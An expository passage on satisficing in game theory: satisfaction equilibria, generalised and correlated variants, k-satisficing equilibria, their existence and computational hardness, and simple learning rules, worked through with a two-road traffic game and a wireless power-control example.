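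Suppose every driver's limit is 27 minutes. Without a toll, any split with 40 to 56 drivers on road A is a satisfaction equilibrium. If road A has a toll, a driver on A should switch to road B whenever B would still be fast enough. Road B can carry up to 60 drivers within the limit, so the only efficient split has 60 on B and 40 on A. One more driver on B would raise its travel time to 27.2 minutes.

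These players satisfice on travel time but optimise on cost. They also need more information than before, since a driver on the toll road must find out whether the free road would be fast enough.

A game can have several efficient equilibria, or none. *Rethinking Power Control in Wireless Networks* (Promponas, Tsiropoulou and Papavassiliou, 2021) proved that in a broad class of power-control games, one efficient equilibrium is best for every device. When other devices use more power, a device suffers more interference and needs more power itself. Suppose all devices start at their lowest power level, and any device that falls short moves up to the lowest level that is sufficient. Power levels only rise, and there are finitely many of them, so the process stops. If each device always has some sufficient level, every device is then satisfied, and no other satisfaction equilibrium lets any device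 use less power. The argument depends on this ordering of actions, which doesn't exist for a choice between two roads, because a driver who switches roads helps some people and delays others.

### Two transmitters on one frequency

Perlaza and colleagues tested their approach in a simulation with two transmitters, each sending to its own receiver on the same frequency band. Each transmitter could choose among 32 power levels, from zero to ten times the noise level, and required a rate of 1.5 bits per second for every hertz of bandwidth. The rate is log₂(1 + S/(N + I)), where S is the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver, N is the noise and I is the interference from the other transmitter. A rate of 1.5 requires S to be at least 1.83 times N + I.

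They compared this with a standard model in which each transmitter maximises its rate, which must be at least 1.5. The solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the actions open to each player also depend on what the others do. In their example, this model has one equilibrium, in which transmitter 2 uses full power and transmitter 1 is silent, so only transmitter 2 gets the required rate. The satisfaction form has many equilibria, and both transmitters get the required rate in all of them.

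To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the noise is 1, the maximum power is 10, and each receiver picks up its own transmitter at full strength. Receiver 1 also picks up half of transmitter 2's power, and receiver 2 picks up a fifth of transmitter 1's. If both transmitters use full power, the ratio of signal to noise plus interference is 10/6, or 1.67, at receiver 1 and 10/3, or 3.33, at receiver 2. Transmitter 1 misses the required rate, and in the standard model it then switches off. But if transmitter 2 lowers its power to 7 and transmitter 1 stays at 10, the ratios become 2.22 and 2.33, and both transmitters reach the required rate.

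In the standard model, transmitter 2 does not lower its power because its payoff always increases with its rate. Suppose instead that it minimises its power to save battery, subject to reaching a rate of 1.5. If transmitter 1 does the same, they settle at powers of about 3.8 and 5.3, and both reach their target rates. Both are still optimising, and Perlaza and colleagues point out that efficient satisfaction equilibria coincide with the generalised Nash equilibria of players who minimise effort. The radio example is therefore good evidence against assuming that a higher rate is always better for a device, but weaker evidence against assuming that devices optimise.

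Goonewardena (2017), in *Distributed Radio Resource Allocation in Wireless Heterogeneous Networks*, also considers maximisers who gain nothing from a rate above the threshold. Any profile that satisfies everybody is then a Nash equilibrium, because each player has the maximum payoff. But capping the payoffs does not ensure this outcome. In the invented example, full power for both transmitters is also a Nash equilibrium, because transmitter 2 already meets its threshold and transmitter 1 cannot raise its rate any further.

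The remaining advantage of the satisfaction form is that it is less demanding. If players maximise some payoff subject to the same requirements, each of their equilibria is also a satisfaction equilibrium, but the reverse need not hold. A satisfaction equilibrium can therefore exist even when the maximising players have no equilibrium. A device also needs to observe only whether its connection is good enough, although a learning rule that uses only this information can get stuck.

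### When some players cannot be satisfied

With a limit of 20 minutes, the two roads can satisfy at most 58 of the 100 drivers. No satisfaction equilibrium exists, so the theory so far does not predict where the drivers will go. *Generalized Satisfaction Equilibrium* (Goonewardena, Perlaza and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker condition for such cases. In a generalised satisfaction equilibrium, every player is either satisfied or has no action that would satisfy them. In symbols, each player i has either aᵢ ∈ fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) or fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = ∅.

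If nobody randomises, the generalised satisfaction equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the game with payoffs of 0 and 1. Bottom and Left in the small table is therefore a generalised satisfaction equilibrium, but not a satisfaction equilibrium. The coin-matching game has no pure Nash equilibrium, so it has no pure generalised satisfaction equilibrium either.

A generalised satisfaction equilibrium is easier to guarantee if players may randomise and each player's standard is a minimum expected payoff. Goonewardena gives a short proof that one exists. By Nash's theorem, the underlying game has a Nash equilibrium. Any player below their threshold there is already doing as well as they can given what the others are doing, so no other strategy would get them to the threshold. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a generalised satisfaction equilibrium for such players.

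Meeting a threshold on average is easier than meeting it with certainty. Drivers who toss coins have an expected trip of about 25 minutes, so they meet a 27-minute limit on average, although they exceed it on some mornings. Under other standards, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. Goonewardena constructs a game in which one player wants to favour the same action as the other, who wants to favour the opposite one. However they randomise, one of them is dissatisfied and could become satisfied by changing strategy, so there is no equilibrium.

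A generalised satisfaction equilibrium can exist where a satisfaction equilibrium does not, but it may leave some or all players unsatisfied. In the two-road game with a limit of 20 minutes, every split with 33 to 75 drivers on road A is a generalised satisfaction equilibrium. With 33 on road A, only those 33 are satisfied, and with 75 on road A, only the 25 on road B are. At every split in between, nobody is satisfied and no single driver can become satisfied by switching roads.

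If drivers can also stay at home, which does not meet their threshold, there is a much better equilibrium in which 33 take road A, 25 take road B, and 42 stay at home, who would not have had a fast enough trip anyway. Network engineers call this admission control. They would like every device that cannot be served to switch off to avoid disturbing the others, but Goonewardena notes that such an equilibrium does not always exist.

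The same caution applies to simulations. In a simulated phone network with 32 users of small base stations, Goonewardena found that more users were satisfied when they had thresholds for energy efficiency than when they maximised it. But when the threshold is on expected payoff, every Nash equilibrium is also a generalised satisfaction equilibrium. Any advantage then depends on which equilibrium the users reach, because the best generalised satisfaction equilibrium satisfies at least as many users as the best Nash equilibrium, while the worst satisfies no more than the worst Nash equilibrium.

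### Finding a satisfactory profile can be hard

Suppose each country on a map is a player who chooses one of three colours and is satisfied if no neighbour has the same colour. A satisfaction equilibrium of this game is a valid colouring of the map. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-hard, so finding a satisfaction equilibrium is at least as hard.

Goonewardena's proof uses the broader family of constraint satisfaction problems, which involve assigning values to variables so that every constraint holds. The proof gives each player one variable and one constraint, adding dummy variables or constraints that always hold if the numbers don't match. Each player chooses their variable's value and is satisfied if their constraint holds, though the constraint may also depend on other players' variables. The game has a satisfaction equilibrium exactly when the original problem has a solution,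 and it takes little time to build. A fast method for finding satisfaction equilibria would therefore solve all these problems quickly.

Finding a generalised equilibrium with at least a given number of satisfied players is no easier than finding one where every player is satisfied, since the given number could be all of them.

Assigning devices to radio channels can be computationally hard even with only two channels. In one example, many devices with different transmission powers are free to use either channel, and two more are fixed, one on each channel. Each fixed device can tolerate interference of up to half the free devices' total power. Both can be satisfied only if the free devices split into two groups with equal total power. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is NP-hard.

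This difficulty also arises without thresholds. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) shows that deciding whether a game has a pure Nash equilibrium is NP-complete when the game has a compact description, even if the pattern of who affects whom is very simple. (A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a proposed solution is easy to check.) For both kinds of equilibrium, the hard cases are games with a complicated structure. For the two roads, we only have to add up capacities. With a limit of 27 minutes, road A can take 56 drivers and road B 60, so a satisfaction equilibrium exists for any population up to 116.

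When players have thresholds on their expected payoff, finding a mixed generalised equilibrium is no harder than finding a mixed Nash equilibrium, because every mixed Nash equilibrium is also a mixed generalised equilibrium. This does not show that the problem is easy, since finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Goonewardena left the difficulty of the general mixed problem open.

### Private information and shared signals

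Players may also have private information that affects their standards. A driver with a child to drop at school might accept a longer trip than one without. In Goonewardena's Bayesian version, a player has a threshold for each type and counts as satisfied only if their strategy meets all of them. In equilibrium, a type misses its threshold only if no strategy would have met it. Such an equilibrium exists in finite games where the thresholds apply to expected payoffs, again because a Nash equilibrium qualifies. But players need the common prior from Harsanyi's model to calculate these expectations, so the Bayesian version requires much of the knowledge that Ross and Chaib-draa wanted to do without.

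White and colleagues instead applied Aumann's correlated equilibrium to the game with payoffs of 0 and 1. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a recommendation, and no player can raise their probability of being satisfied by disobeying it if the others obey theirs.

Suppose the limit is 24 minutes. Road A can meet it for at most 46 drivers and road B for at most 45, so the 100 drivers cannot all be satisfied at once. Each morning a navigation service picks 46 drivers at random for road A and sends the other 54 to road B. Those on A take 23.8 minutes and are satisfied. Those on B take 25.8 minutes and are not, but a driver who switched to A would still be unsatisfied, because the trip there would then take 24.1 minutes. Each driver is therefore satisfied on 46 per cent of mornings on average. At the even split, which is also a generalised equilibrium, no driver would ever be satisfied.

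White and colleagues present a theorem that every mixed generalised equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Their definition of a mixed generalised equilibrium requires each player to be satisfied either always or never. This is too weak for the theorem because it allows a player who is never satisfied to have a better action. At Bottom and Right in the small table, both players are dissatisfied, so the profile meets the definition, yet the row player could become satisfied by switching to Top. The original definition of a generalised equilibrium rules this out, and the theorem holds once we add that requirement.

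Correlated equilibria also appear easier to reach. White and colleagues simulated 20 users competing for ten resources of limited capacity. The users reached an equilibrium in 96 per cent of runs when they followed Hart and Mas-Colell's regret procedure, and in 73 per cent when they followed a version in which users know only whether they themselves were satisfied. About three quarters of the users were satisfied in both cases, because there was not enough capacity for all of them.

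### Standards that are too high or too low

The usefulness of a satisfaction equilibrium depends heavily on the thresholds. The table below shows how the two-road game changes when all 100 drivers share the same limit. An action profile specifies which road each driver takes, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ profiles.

| Limit in minutes | Drivers on road A in a satisfaction equilibrium | Share of all action profiles |
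|---|---|---|
| 24 | none possible | 0% |
| 25 | 50 | 8% |
| 26 | 45 to 53 | 62% |
| 27 | 40 to 56 | 89% |
| 28 | 35 to 60 | 98% |
| 30 | 25 to 66 | over 99.9% |

With a limit of 24 minutes there is no equilibrium, and with a limit of 28 minutes almost any split of drivers is one. With a limit of exactly 25 minutes, the only possible split is the Nash equilibrium, but drivers would need to know the formulas for both roads to choose that limit, and it would stop working if one more driver joined them.

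White and colleagues found a similar sharp drop in satisfied users when they simulated a wireless network with 100 users within reach of ten base stations. When each user required 1.5 or 2 megabits per second, the regret procedure led to a profile that satisfied all of them. When the requirement rose to 2.2, the procedure ended at a generalised equilibrium with 52 satisfied users. These are single examples, and another equilibrium might have satisfied more users at the higher requirement.

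Whether a large set of equilibria is a problem depends on the purpose. It is useful to an engineer who wants every call to go through, because almost any arrangement will work and small disturbances do no harm. The engineer also knows the threshold in advance, because the application determines it. Satisfaction games are now also used in underwater communication and control systems, where designers can specify what is good enough.

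The same abundance is a serious weakness for an economist who wants to predict behaviour. If drivers have a limit of 30 minutes, the theory predicts little more than that trips will take at most 30 minutes. Worse, any profile is a satisfaction equilibrium if each player's threshold is no higher than the payoff they receive. An observer who infers the thresholds from the outcome will therefore always find that the theory fits. To test it on real drivers, one would have to learn their limits separately, for example by asking them before looking at the traffic.

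## What is an equilibrium when each player settles for one of its best few actions?

Pradelski and Tarbush's k-satisficing equilibrium requires only that each player's action be one of their k best replies to the other players' actions. Unlike a satisfaction equilibrium, it does not use thresholds.

The limit kᵢ can differ between players. If it equals player i's number of actions, every action is acceptable for that player. Raising a limit can add equilibria but never removes one, so every pure Nash equilibrium (k = 1) is also an equilibrium for any larger k.

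Pradelski and Tarbush offer several reasons why someone might settle for less than the best. People may consider only some of their options, or stop searching early. Salvador Barberà and his co-authors showed in 2022 that an observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish many such habits from picking one of the top k options. People may also pass over the best option on purpose, as when someone takes the second-best to avoid seeming greedy, an example from the economist Amartya Sen.

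### The Halving game

In Pradelski and Tarbush's Halving game, two players each ask for between 1 and 10 marbles, and normally each receives what they asked for. But a player who asks for half of the other's request, rounded down, receives 11 marbles, and the other receives none. Also, a player who asks for more than 5 when the other asks for 1 receives only 4.

The game has no pure Nash equilibrium. The best response to 10 is 5, to 5 is 2, to 2 is 1, and to 1 is 5 again. Every other request leads into the same cycle.

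If both players ask for 10, each receives 10. Either player could have earned more only by asking for 5, so 10 is each player's second-best request. This is the only equilibrium for k = 2. For k = 3 there are four equilibria, in which each player asks for 9 or 10, and for k = 4 there are nine. In Double or Dozen, another of Pradelski and Tarbush's games, each increase in k at first adds only one profile in a hundred.

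The Halving game was designed to distinguish satisficing from a theory in which players reason a few steps ahead, each best responding to a guess about how the other reasons. Players who reason two or more steps ahead always request 5 or less, while satisficers with a small k request nearly the maximum.

An ε-equilibrium gives the same profiles as the rank rule here. When both players ask for 10, each gets one marble fewer than with a best response, and no other profile keeps both players' losses that low. Tolerances of two and three marbles likewise match k = 3 and k = 4.

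If the reward for halving rises from 11 marbles to 1,000, every rank stays the same, because 11 was already the highest payoff. Both players asking for 10 is still the only equilibrium for k = 2, but each now gives up 990 marbles. An ε-equilibrium exists only if the tolerance is at least four marbles. At four, the only one is for both players to ask for 1, where each receives one marble and could have had at most 5. Asking for 1 is only the eighth-best response to 1, so this profile first qualifies under the rank-based definition at k = 8.

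The second-best action can therefore be almost as bad as the worst. A player might plausibly choose to give up one marble, but a player who gives up 990 has probably not noticed the better request.

### Games with no equilibrium

Some games have no k-satisficing equilibrium even when k is large. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game of this kind as a building block. In the three-player version, each player names 0, 1 or 2, and they add up the three numbers. Player 1 adds 1 to the total, player 2 adds 2 and player 3 adds 3. Each then divides by 3 and receives the remainder as a payoff.

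If everybody names 0, player 1 gets 1, player 2 gets 2 and player 3 gets 0. Player 3 would do better by naming either of the other numbers, but then another player would get 0. At every profile the three payoffs are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so somebody is always playing their worst response. The game therefore has no equilibrium for k = 2, while for k = 3 every profile is an equilibrium.

Pradelski and Tarbush study games in which n players have m actions each and every player settles for any of its k best actions. They prove that some game has no equilibrium when k is m − ⌈m/n⌉, where ⌈m/n⌉ is m/n rounded up. If k is one higher, every game has an equilibrium. For two players with ten actions each, this means that some game has no equilibrium when k is 5, but every game has one when k is 6.

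With k = 5, a game may have no equilibrium. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10, and one wins if both numbers are odd or both are even, while the other wins otherwise. The loser could have won with any of five other numbers, so the loser's choice ranks sixth. With k = 6, each player rules out at most 40% of the profiles. Together they rule out at most 80%, so at least 20% always remain as equilibria.

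This guarantee weakens as the number of players grows. Once there are at least as many players as actions, it holds only for k = m, where every combination of actions is an equilibrium. In typical games, however, having more players makes an equilibrium more likely.

### Counting profiles in a random game

Game theorists draw games at random to find out what is typical. For each player and each combination of the others' actions, they rank the player's own actions in random order, independently of every other ranking. This makes every game without ties equally likely.

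In such a game, any given action of player i is among the top kᵢ of mᵢ actions with probability kᵢ/mᵢ. A profile is an equilibrium if this is true of every player, so its probability is

(k₁/m₁) × (k₂/m₂) × … × (kₙ/mₙ).

There are m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ profiles. When we multiply the two expressions, the numbers of actions cancel, so the expected number of equilibria is k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ.

With ten players and three actions each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 profiles. On average, one of them is a pure Nash equilibrium, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, or 1.7 per cent, are equilibria for k = 2. If each player had 100 actions instead, there would be 10²⁰ profiles, but the expected numbers of equilibria would still be one and 1,024.

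Setting k = 2 rules out 98.3 per cent of profiles, but still leaves about a thousand candidates for what the players will do. As the number of players grows, the percentage of profiles admitted falls but their number rises. With 20 players, k = 2 admits only 0.03 per cent of profiles, which is still more than a million.

The small percentage also makes the theory seem more informative about any one player than it is. The share is 1.7 per cent because it is the product of ten factors of two thirds, one for each player. If we know what the other nine are doing, k = 2 rules out one of the tenth player's three actions, whereas requiring a best response rules out two.

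Pradelski and Tarbush define a solution concept's precision as the share of profiles it excludes. The weakest version of their concept that still restricts every player only requires players to avoid their worst action. In every game, this version excludes at least 1/m of the profiles, where m is the smallest number of actions that any player has. In a random game with many players, it usually excludes far more, because each additional player makes it more likely that someone is playing their worst action.

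They state that this precision is close to 100 per cent in nearly all games with many players, whatever the number of actions, which is too strong. With 100 players who have 10,000 actions each, the expected share of profiles where nobody plays their worst action is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰, or 99 per cent. The theorem is correct for a fixed number of actions, but if that number grows with the number of players, the theorem needs a limit on how fast it grows.

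### When all but one player best respond

Games have one pure Nash equilibrium on average, but some have none. When two players have two actions each, there are 16 possible patterns of best responses. Only the two that resemble the coin-matching game have no pure Nash equilibrium, so seven games in eight have at least one. As the number of players grows, this share falls to about 63 per cent.

The figure comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of successes in very many unlikely trials. Suppose each of 59,049 profiles had a probability of 1/59,049 of being an equilibrium, independently of the others. The probability that none was an equilibrium would be (1 − 1/59,049)⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹, which is almost exactly 1/e, or 37 per cent, so 63 per cent of games would have a pure Nash equilibrium. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) cites the same limit for games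 where the number of actions grows instead.

Pradelski and Tarbush then look for profiles in which at most one player chooses a second-best action and everyone else best responds. With ten players and three actions each, there are 59,049 profiles. The probability that all ten players are at their best in a given profile is 1/59,049. The probability that a particular player is at second-best and the other nine are at their best is also 1/59,049. Adding the first probability to those for the ten players gives 11/59,049, so the expected number of such profiles is 11. With n players it is n + 1.

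If the Poisson approximation holds, nearly all random games with many players have a profile where every player best responds, except possibly one who plays its second-best action. The share of n-player games without such a profile is then e⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, or about one in 60,000 for ten players.

The approximation needs checking because the profiles are not independent. Two profiles that differ only in player 1's action both depend on how player 1 ranks the available actions against the same choices by the other nine players. If two profiles differ in the actions of two or more players, no ranking affects both. With ten players and three actions each, every profile is therefore related to only 20 others.

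The Chen–Stein method bounds the error that these relations cause by adding two sums over pairs of related profiles. The first sum is of the products of their separate probabilities of qualifying, and it includes each profile paired with itself. It equals 59,049 × 21 × (11/59,049)², or 0.043. The second sum is of the probabilities that both profiles in a pair qualify, and it equals 0.010. The error is therefore at most 0.053, so at least 94 per cent of games with ten players and three actions have the required profile.

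Pradelski and Tarbush publish a simpler but much looser bound. With three actions per player it is

60n(n + 1)²/2ⁿ.

With ten players, the published bound is 70.9, which is useless because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. The bound falls below 1 at 19 players and reaches 0.03 at 25. Much of the slack comes from treating the number of profiles as 2ⁿ when it is actually 3ⁿ. The line of the proof just before the final simplifications gives 0.31 for ten players, so the theorem applies to much smaller groups than the published bound suggests.

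### Who is allowed to be second-best?

The theorem does not hold if we choose in advance which player may use a second-best action. If only player 1 may, the expected number of suitable profiles in a ten-player game is two instead of eleven, and about 1 − e⁻², or 86 per cent, of games have at least one. This share does not approach 100 per cent as the number of players grows. The table compares the possibilities for ten players with three actions each.

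| Who may be second-best | Expected number of profiles | Poisson estimate of games with none |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 37% |
| Player 1 | 2 | 14% |
| Players 1 and 2 | 4 | 2% |
| Any one player | 11 | 0.002% |
| Everybody | 1,024 | no higher than in the row above |

If two players are known to be easily satisfied, 98 per cent of games have an equilibrium. But Pradelski and Tarbush describe their result as showing that stable outcomes exist in general if a single player departs very slightly from optimising. That describes the profile, in which only one player takes a second-best action, better than it describes what the players must be willing to accept. The profile is reliably stable only if that player will settle for second-best, and since it could be any player, all of them may need a limit of 2.

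If every player may settle for its second-best action, there are about 1,024 equilibria on average, and only 11 of them have at most one player doing so. The definition gives the players no reason to end up at one of those 11, so they may depart from optimising much more than the theorem suggests.

### The same result with a small tolerance

A similar result holds when players tolerate a payoff loss of up to ε instead of settling for one of their best few actions. In *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2025) proved that if payoffs are independent random draws from a continuous distribution, then for any ε above zero, the probability that a pure ε-equilibrium exists approaches one as the number of players grows.

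Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each player has three actions. An action is best with probability 1/3 and within 0.1 of the best with probability 0.433. With n players, the expected number of ε-equilibria for ε = 0.1 is (3 × 0.433)ⁿ, which grows by 30 per cent with each new player and reaches about 14 with ten players. With a tolerance of 0.01, each new player adds only 3 per cent, so it takes many more players for equilibria to become plentiful.

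The two relaxations distribute the losses differently. In the ε-equilibrium, all ten players may lose up to 0.1. In the profile with one second-best player, nine lose nothing and the tenth loses on average a quarter of the payoff range, the average gap between the best and second-best of three such draws. The existence of equilibria in large random games is therefore a weak reason to prefer ranks. A better reason is that ranks don't require measuring how strongly people prefer one thing to another.

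### Real games are not random draws

In a random game, a player's preferences against one combination of opponents' actions are unrelated to their preferences against any other. In traffic, by contrast, if one driver among 100 changes roads, everyone else's travel times change only slightly. The even split of drivers is a pure Nash equilibrium, so it is stable without anyone settling for second-best. Games where individuals have little influence, or where only totals matter, make up a vanishing share of randomly drawn games, but they are common in economics.

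The 63 per cent figure also depends on how the players' random payoffs at a given profile relate to one another. Scarsini and Rinott (2000), in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*, found that if these payoffs are positively correlated, so that what suits one player tends to suit the others, nearly all large games have a pure Nash equilibrium.

In games at the other extreme, one player's gain is always a loss to the rest. Pradelski and Tarbush's work on tolerated losses includes a model of such games, with payoffs that typically vary by about one unit. In this model, if players have enough actions, the probability of a pure ε-equilibrium approaches zero for every ε below one half. The game of odd and even numbers is also pure conflict, and it has no k-satisficing equilibrium even for k = 5. Small relaxations can therefore fail to produce an equilibrium in the situations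 where Nash equilibria are hardest to find.

Ties between payoffs also increase the expected number of pure Nash equilibria. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019), in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, studied random games with two actions per player in which payoffs can be equal. If a player is indifferent between the two actions 5 per cent of the time, each action is a best response with probability 0.525, and the expected number of equilibria with n players is (2 × 0.525)ⁿ. With 100 players this is about 130, compared with one when there are no ties.

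Whether ties matter depends on how finely people distinguish payoffs. Pradelski and Tarbush show that if the number of distinguishable payoff levels grows more slowly than the number of players, pure Nash equilibria almost always exist in the limit. If it grows faster, the probability that one exists returns to 63 per cent. Drivers who cannot tell a 25-minute trip from a 26-minute one may therefore reach a stable arrangement even if none of them would knowingly accept a slower trip.

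The 63 per cent figure still holds under one departure from full independence, in which each player's payoffs depend only on the actions of their neighbours in a sufficiently well-connected network. But the figure describes a mathematical collection of games, and nobody has shown that 37 per cent of the situations people face lack a pure Nash equilibrium.

### Players whose aims nearly agree

Pradelski and Tarbush also have an existence theorem that involves no random draws. It starts from ordinal potential games, in which all the profiles can be ranked so that a player who changes action alone gains exactly when the new profile ranks higher. Nobody can gain by moving alone from a top-ranked profile, so that profile is a pure Nash equilibrium. The two-road game is a potential game.

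In an approximate ordinal potential game, players' preferences may differ from the common ranking of profiles to a limited extent. At each profile, the number of other actions that player i prefers to the current one may exceed the number that lead to a higher-ranked profile by at most kᵢ − 1. At the top of the ranking, no action leads higher, so player i prefers at most kᵢ − 1 other actions, and the current action is among the player's top kᵢ. This holds for every player, so the profile is a k-satisficing equilibrium.

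Pradelski and Tarbush illustrate this with an oligopoly, an industry with a few large firms. Each firm chooses a production process and wants to avoid inputs that many rivals use. If the firms care about nothing else, there is a pure Nash equilibrium. But there may be none if each firm, when choosing between equally crowded processes, prefers the one used by a particular competitor, for example because customers have trained their workers on that competitor's tools.

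In a small invented example of this, four firms choose among three processes, each with its own input. Firm 1 likes to be with firm 2, firm 2 with firm 3, firm 3 with firm 4, and firm 4 with firm 1. In the most even arrangement, two firms share a process and the other two are alone. A firm in the pair would share with exactly one other firm wherever it went, so it prefers to be with the firm it likes. No two firms like each other, so at least one of the pair wants to move. In any less even arrangement, some firm wants to move to a less crowded process. So whatever the arrangement, at least one firm wants to move.

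With k = 2, however, the most even arrangements are equilibria. A firm that wants to leave the pair prefers only one of the two other processes, so its current process ranks second, and the firms that are alone do not want to move. The common ranking here orders arrangements by how evenly they spread the firms, and by the theorem the 36 at the top are equilibria. Another 18, with two firms on each of two processes, are also equilibria, because each firm prefers only the empty process. The prediction is therefore not very precise, since it allows 54 of the 81 profiles and excludes only those with three or four firms on the same process.

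Every game is an approximate potential game for a large enough k, so the theorem is useful only where the required k is small. Pradelski and Tarbush expect k to be small when people have mostly common interests and a few personal ones, such as when neighbours pay for a public good that each values slightly differently. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Double or Dozen has an equilibrium for k = 2 but is not an approximate potential game for k = 2.

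*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) takes an older approach based on payoffs instead of ranks. It measures how close a game is to a potential game and describes approximate outcomes with ε-equilibria. If every player's gain from every possible switch differs by at most ε between the two games, a pure Nash equilibrium of the potential game is an ε-equilibrium of the actual one. This approach suits the oligopoly better if we know how much each firm would pay to be with its favourite competitor. If we know only each firm's order of preference, we have to use the rank version.

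### Finding an equilibrium

Allowing players to choose lower-ranked actions does not make equilibria easier to compute in the worst case. Ahunbay and colleagues studied the weakest requirement that still restricts every player, which is that nobody plays their worst response. They proved that, for games with compact descriptions and any fixed number of actions, deciding whether such a profile exists is NP-complete, as it is for a pure Nash equilibrium. The problem is also NP-complete for every requirement in between, where each player must play one of its k best responses.

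The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to find inputs to a circuit, each 0 or 1, that make its output true. When each player has three actions, each input becomes a group of three players in the remainder game. If the members of each group all name 0 or all name 1, and these values solve the puzzle, every player receives a bonus that they all lose if any one of them changes action. Otherwise nobody gets the bonus, and at least one player in each group is playing their worst response. The game therefore has a suitable profile exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

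In potential games a solution always exists, but finding it can be hard. Players who take turns improving their payoffs must eventually stop, because each improvement moves them up the common ranking, but this can take an exponential number of steps. Computer scientists put search problems of this kind in the class PLS. Ahunbay and colleagues proved that finding a profile where nobody plays their worst response is PLS-complete in potential games, which makes it as hard as finding a pure Nash equilibrium there. They also found that in one class of games with many actions and only a few neighbours per player, a profile without worst responses always exists and a randomised method finds it efficiently, even though deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists remains NP-complete.

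The problem also becomes easy if some players are allowed to do badly. Suppose everybody has ten actions and chooses one at random. On average, nine tenths of the players avoid their worst action and one tenth play a best response. Some profile must do at least as well as the average, and Ahunbay and colleagues give an efficient randomised method for finding one. In general, finding a profile where a share α of the players choose from the top share β of their actions is easy if α is at most β, and NP-hard if α is greater.

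These results are consistent with the theorem about random games, because the hard games are built around difficult puzzles that a random draw would almost never produce. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that in nearly all large random games with a limited number of actions, players who keep choosing from their top k actions eventually settle at an equilibrium, for any k of at least 2.

### What counts as an action

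With only two roads, k = 2 allows every profile and k = 1 allows only the Nash equilibria. When players have two actions, the theorem about random games implies that nearly all games have a profile where every player but one best responds, and the remaining player may be choosing the worse of its two actions.

Which outcomes are equilibria also depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If 60 drivers take road A, their trip lasts 28 minutes, while road B takes 23. Road A ranks second, so a driver who settles for either of the best two actions (k = 2) is content. If road B has two equally fast lanes and the modeller lists them as separate actions, road A ranks third and the same driver is dissatisfied with the same trip.

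Requiring players to avoid their worst response also has no effect if every action has an exact copy, because, as Ahunbay and colleagues point out, no action is then strictly worse than all the others. The researchers therefore could not extend their hardness proofs from two actions to larger numbers just by copying actions.

Anyone applying the theory has to decide what counts as a separate action and how large k should be. Pradelski and Tarbush leave it to future research to explain where k comes from. They devised a test that finds the smallest k consistent with observed choices, but its result also depends on the list of actions. A limit on travel time does not have this problem, because counting each lane of road B as a separate action does not change a travel time of 28 minutes.

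## Can players who change course only when dissatisfied reach an equilibrium?

At a satisfaction equilibrium no player has a reason to change action, but the players still have to reach one. The simplest rule uses one bit of information per round. Satisfied players keep their action, and the others pick one at random from all their actions. Perlaza and colleagues adapted this rule from earlier work for use in radio devices, where the receiver only needs to report whether the connection was good enough.

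### Drawing again until satisfied

In the earlier example of 100 drivers with a limit of 27 minutes, suppose 70 start on road A. Those 70 redraw, while the 30 on road B stay. If the 70 toss fair coins, about half of them move, which puts about 65 drivers on road B. The trip there now takes 28 minutes, so the drivers on B toss coins the next evening. The first round of tosses has only a 14 per cent chance of satisfying everybody, and on average the drivers need between two and three weeks to get there. If they instead use a weighted coin and move with a probability of 30 per cent, the first round succeeds 97 per cent of the time. With many players, the drawing probabilities can matter more than the rule itself.

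Perlaza and colleagues left the choice of probabilities open. In their simulation of the two transmitters, favouring power levels that a device had rarely tried was not much faster than drawing all levels with equal probability. In 80 per cent of the runs where both transmitters reached their required rate, they did so within 20 updates. In the other runs, about 30 per cent of the total, one transmitter stopped at a power level that satisfied it whatever the other did, and the other then could not reach its required rate at any level.

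That happens easily with the invented numbers used earlier for this game. Transmitter 2 is satisfied with any power above 5.5, whatever transmitter 1 does, but if its power is above 8.9, transmitter 1 misses its target even at full power. With 32 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 10, four are above 8.9. Between 14 and 26 levels satisfy transmitter 2, depending on transmitter 1's power, so each time it draws a satisfying level, the chance that the level is one of those four is between 15 and 29 per cent.

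Perlaza and colleagues suggest that a satisfied device could escape by moving anyway when it detects that others have been dissatisfied for a long time, but they point out that this takes more than one bit of feedback.

### A flaw in the convergence proof

Perlaza and colleagues also present a proof that the rule always reaches a satisfaction equilibrium in finite time under three conditions. The game must be finite, it must have a satisfaction equilibrium, and every player must always have some satisfactory action, whatever the others do. The third condition excludes the trap in the radio game. According to the proof, every action has a positive chance of being drawn, so every profile, including an equilibrium, will eventually come up.

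Satisfied players do not draw a new action, so a profile that requires one of them to change action cannot come up until something makes that player dissatisfied. The three conditions do not ensure that anything ever will.

A three-player game from *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap is real. The paper counts players as satisfied if they are playing a best response. Player 1 chooses T, M or B, player 2 chooses L, C or R, and player 3 chooses X, Y or Z. The table lists the satisfied players at each of the 27 profiles.

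| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3: X | Player 3: Y | Player 3: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, L | none | none | 1 and 3 |
| T, C | none | none | 2 and 3 |
| T, R | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| M, L | none | 1 and 3 | none |
| M, C | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| M, R | none | 2 and 3 | none |
| B, L | all three | none | none |
| B, C | none | none | 2 and 3 |
| B, R | none | 2 and 3 | none |

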